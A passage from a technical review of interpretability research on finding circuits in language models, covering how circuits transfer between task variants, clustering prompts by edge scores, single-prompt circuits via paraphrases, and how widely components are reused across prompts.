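Even prompts for a single task may rely on different mechanisms, so researchers could mix mechanisms by accident. Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of four tasks, usually changing one feature at a time, such as the number of people in an IOI prompt or the wording of an addition problem. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

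Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

- In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of them did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

Four of the seven pairs were IOI variants. For example, circuits failed to transfer between prompts with ordinary names and prompts with labels such as "Person X" in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the prompts with labels, while the circuit for labels scored 0.83. On the prompts with names, the circuit for labels scored 0.60 and the circuit for names scored 0.73. The other three pairs came from entity binding with eight objects, and compared questions about the last object with questions about an earlier one.

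The test probably overstates how well circuits transfer, because it counts only low scores as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the last object scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, while the circuit for first-object questions scored 0.80 on them. The test counted the 1.22 as a success, although it means the circuit exceeded the full model's average performance, possibly by leaving out harmful components.

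### Clustering prompts by their edge scores

The variants were known in advance, but in most datasets nobody knows which prompts share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues therefore group prompts automatically before looking for circuits:

1. Compute an EAP-IG score for every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
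3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into K clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each prompt to the nearest cluster centre and then recomputes the centres.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-discovery method on each cluster separately.

In mixed datasets for all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2 small, the method formed four clusters of IOI prompts and three of prompts that continue a repeated sequence. The circuits for each task had high faithfulness on that task's prompts and almost none on the other's. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks.

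The results within tasks were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed this split less strongly. Random groups produced such a split in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

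Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of clusters in these experiments, because their automatic rule produced a median of ten clusters for sets of two or three variants. That would have split prompts from a single variant among several circuits.

They don't report whether any component has opposite signs in different clusters. The second step also removes the signs before the clustering begins, as this invented example with three edges shows:

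| Prompt | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C | Marks after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0, 1, 1 |

Prompts 1 and 2 have identical marks, so they are in the same cluster, where A's mean score is still 0. Prompts 3 and 4 form the other cluster, where C's mean is 0.6, compared with 0.3 over all four prompts. Clustering corrects the dilution of C but not the cancellation of A. Skipping the second step would preserve the signs. Rai and colleagues say skipping it gives similar results, but they don't report signs for those clusters either.

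Clusters can still separate opposite signs if the prompts also differ in which edges are active. In GPT-2 small, the clusters for one set of IOI prompts roughly followed the order of the names. A head that helps with one order and hurts with the other would have mostly positive effects in one cluster and mostly negative effects in another. In Qwen and Llama, both orders shared a cluster, so such a head's effects could still cancel. A researcher could check whether clusters separate the signs by computing each component's signed mean in each cluster and testing any change of sign between clusters on new prompts.

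### A circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the part of a model that produces its answer to one particular question. Scoring the edges on that question alone gave poor circuits, but they noticed that scores from a paraphrase sometimes gave a good one. Their method, Best-of-N, makes use of this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score every edge separately on the original question and on each paraphrase.
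3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one that comes closest to the full model's result.

They measure closeness by dividing the circuit's absolute error by the gap between the model's results on the clean and corrupted questions, then subtracting this from 1, with a minimum score of 0. Errors in either direction lower the score, so they can't cancel when averaged over questions.

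Wu and Barez tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, had an average score of about 0.6. When they scored edges only on the original question, they needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach the same score.

Some of this advantage comes from choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question used to evaluate it. But on astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone doesn't explain the advantage. Adding random noise to the original question's scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. The ten circuits therefore don't necessarily represent ten mechanisms, since small changes in the scores can determine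 which edges are included.

The circuits also share some edges. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each. One came from the prompt itself, five from other IOI prompts used as paraphrases, and one from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, and another 23 were in every circuit except the one from the original prompt.

Averaging the scores over a question and its paraphrases worked no better than using the question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging dilutes the scores of edges that are crucial only for the original wording. Scores with opposite signs could also cancel and lower the averages, but Wu and Barez don't report how often an edge's score changed sign between paraphrases.

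Averaging scores over a whole dataset seems to help on IOI. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, the circuit found from averaged scores recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute the difference partly to noisy gradients, which averaging smooths out. However, the 65% was calculated over the whole dataset, where errors on different prompts can offset each other, while the figure for single prompts is an average of separate scores.

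### Components that recur across prompts

Averaging dilutes a component's effect more when the component matters for fewer prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how widely components are shared across prompts for six tasks in five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. They took the top-scoring 10% of components on each prompt as that prompt's circuit, then built a consensus circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They define reuse as the average share of a single prompt's circuit that is also in the consensus circuit.

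Median reuse was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. A different scoring method gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Reuse also depends on the threshold. When Li and Subramani required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit, mean reuse for heads and MLP blocks fell to 38.5%.

These figures suggest that dilution is usually a minor problem for heads and MLP blocks, because mostly the same ones score highly from prompt to prompt. Dilution is a much bigger concern for neurons, because many of them may act strongly on only a few prompts, like head S above. Analyzing single prompts or groups of similar prompts may therefore help more with neurons.

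How often a component is reused across prompts doesn't show whether its effect changes sign. Head S has low reuse but never hurts. If a researcher ranks components by absolute score, the earlier head P could appear in every prompt's circuit, even though it helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half.

Components that recur across a task's prompts may also not be specific to that task. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points, so the few neurons that recur within a task seem more specific to it. IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit didn't change the model's accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the 14 MLP blocks among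 them do general work that many tasks need.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues found that circuits can differ even when the computation appears to be the same. In their copying task, described earlier, they varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control set of words sampled by their natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

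In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had surprisingly little in common, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385, so the choice of sample explains most of the difference between circuits. Even so, circuits from one sample were almost exactly as accurate on another sample from the same band.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found in only one condition affected only that condition. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. If these edges as a group had the opposite effect in the other conditions, adding them would have lowered accuracy there.

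In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% across the five models. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If the model can do the same job through several routes, ACDC may keep one route in one circuit and another in the next. An edge absent from a circuit may therefore still be active in the model.

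To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they also trained small transformers in which the first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits from different samples of the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

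### When to divide the prompts

These results are compatible with the seven failures to transfer that Rai and colleagues found, because the two studies changed different things. Using rarer words does not change the copying rule, but replacing names with labels or asking about a different position in a list may require a different computation.

The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are harder to interpret. Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this to rarer words having larger circuits, not to separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that explanation doesn't apply directly to their pairs. However, harder prompts might still need more parts of the same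 mechanism.

Separate circuits for two groups of prompts are most informative when neither circuit works on the other group's prompts. This failure should also be larger than the differences between circuits from repeated searches on the same group, and between circuits from random groups of the same sizes. The threshold that Rai and colleagues used accounts for the choice of test prompts, but not for how much a circuit changes when a researcher repeats the search on new prompts.

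A component can have opposite effects in two groups of prompts without taking part in two mechanisms. The head discussed earlier adds 0.5 to option A's logit in both groups, so a single description covers both, even though the sign of its effect depends on which answer is correct. Two mechanisms can also exist without any change of sign, if each uses components that are inactive in the other.

Prompts that share components don't necessarily share a mechanism, either. Makou and colleagues cite IOI research by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which the same head kept its general role but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates. A comparison of edge lists would not show this difference.

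If two groups' circuits differ in their edges but work equally well on both groups, there is little reason to describe them as two mechanisms. For such cases, Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs. This removes many accidental differences between circuits, but it can't recover a component whose effects cancel in every run.
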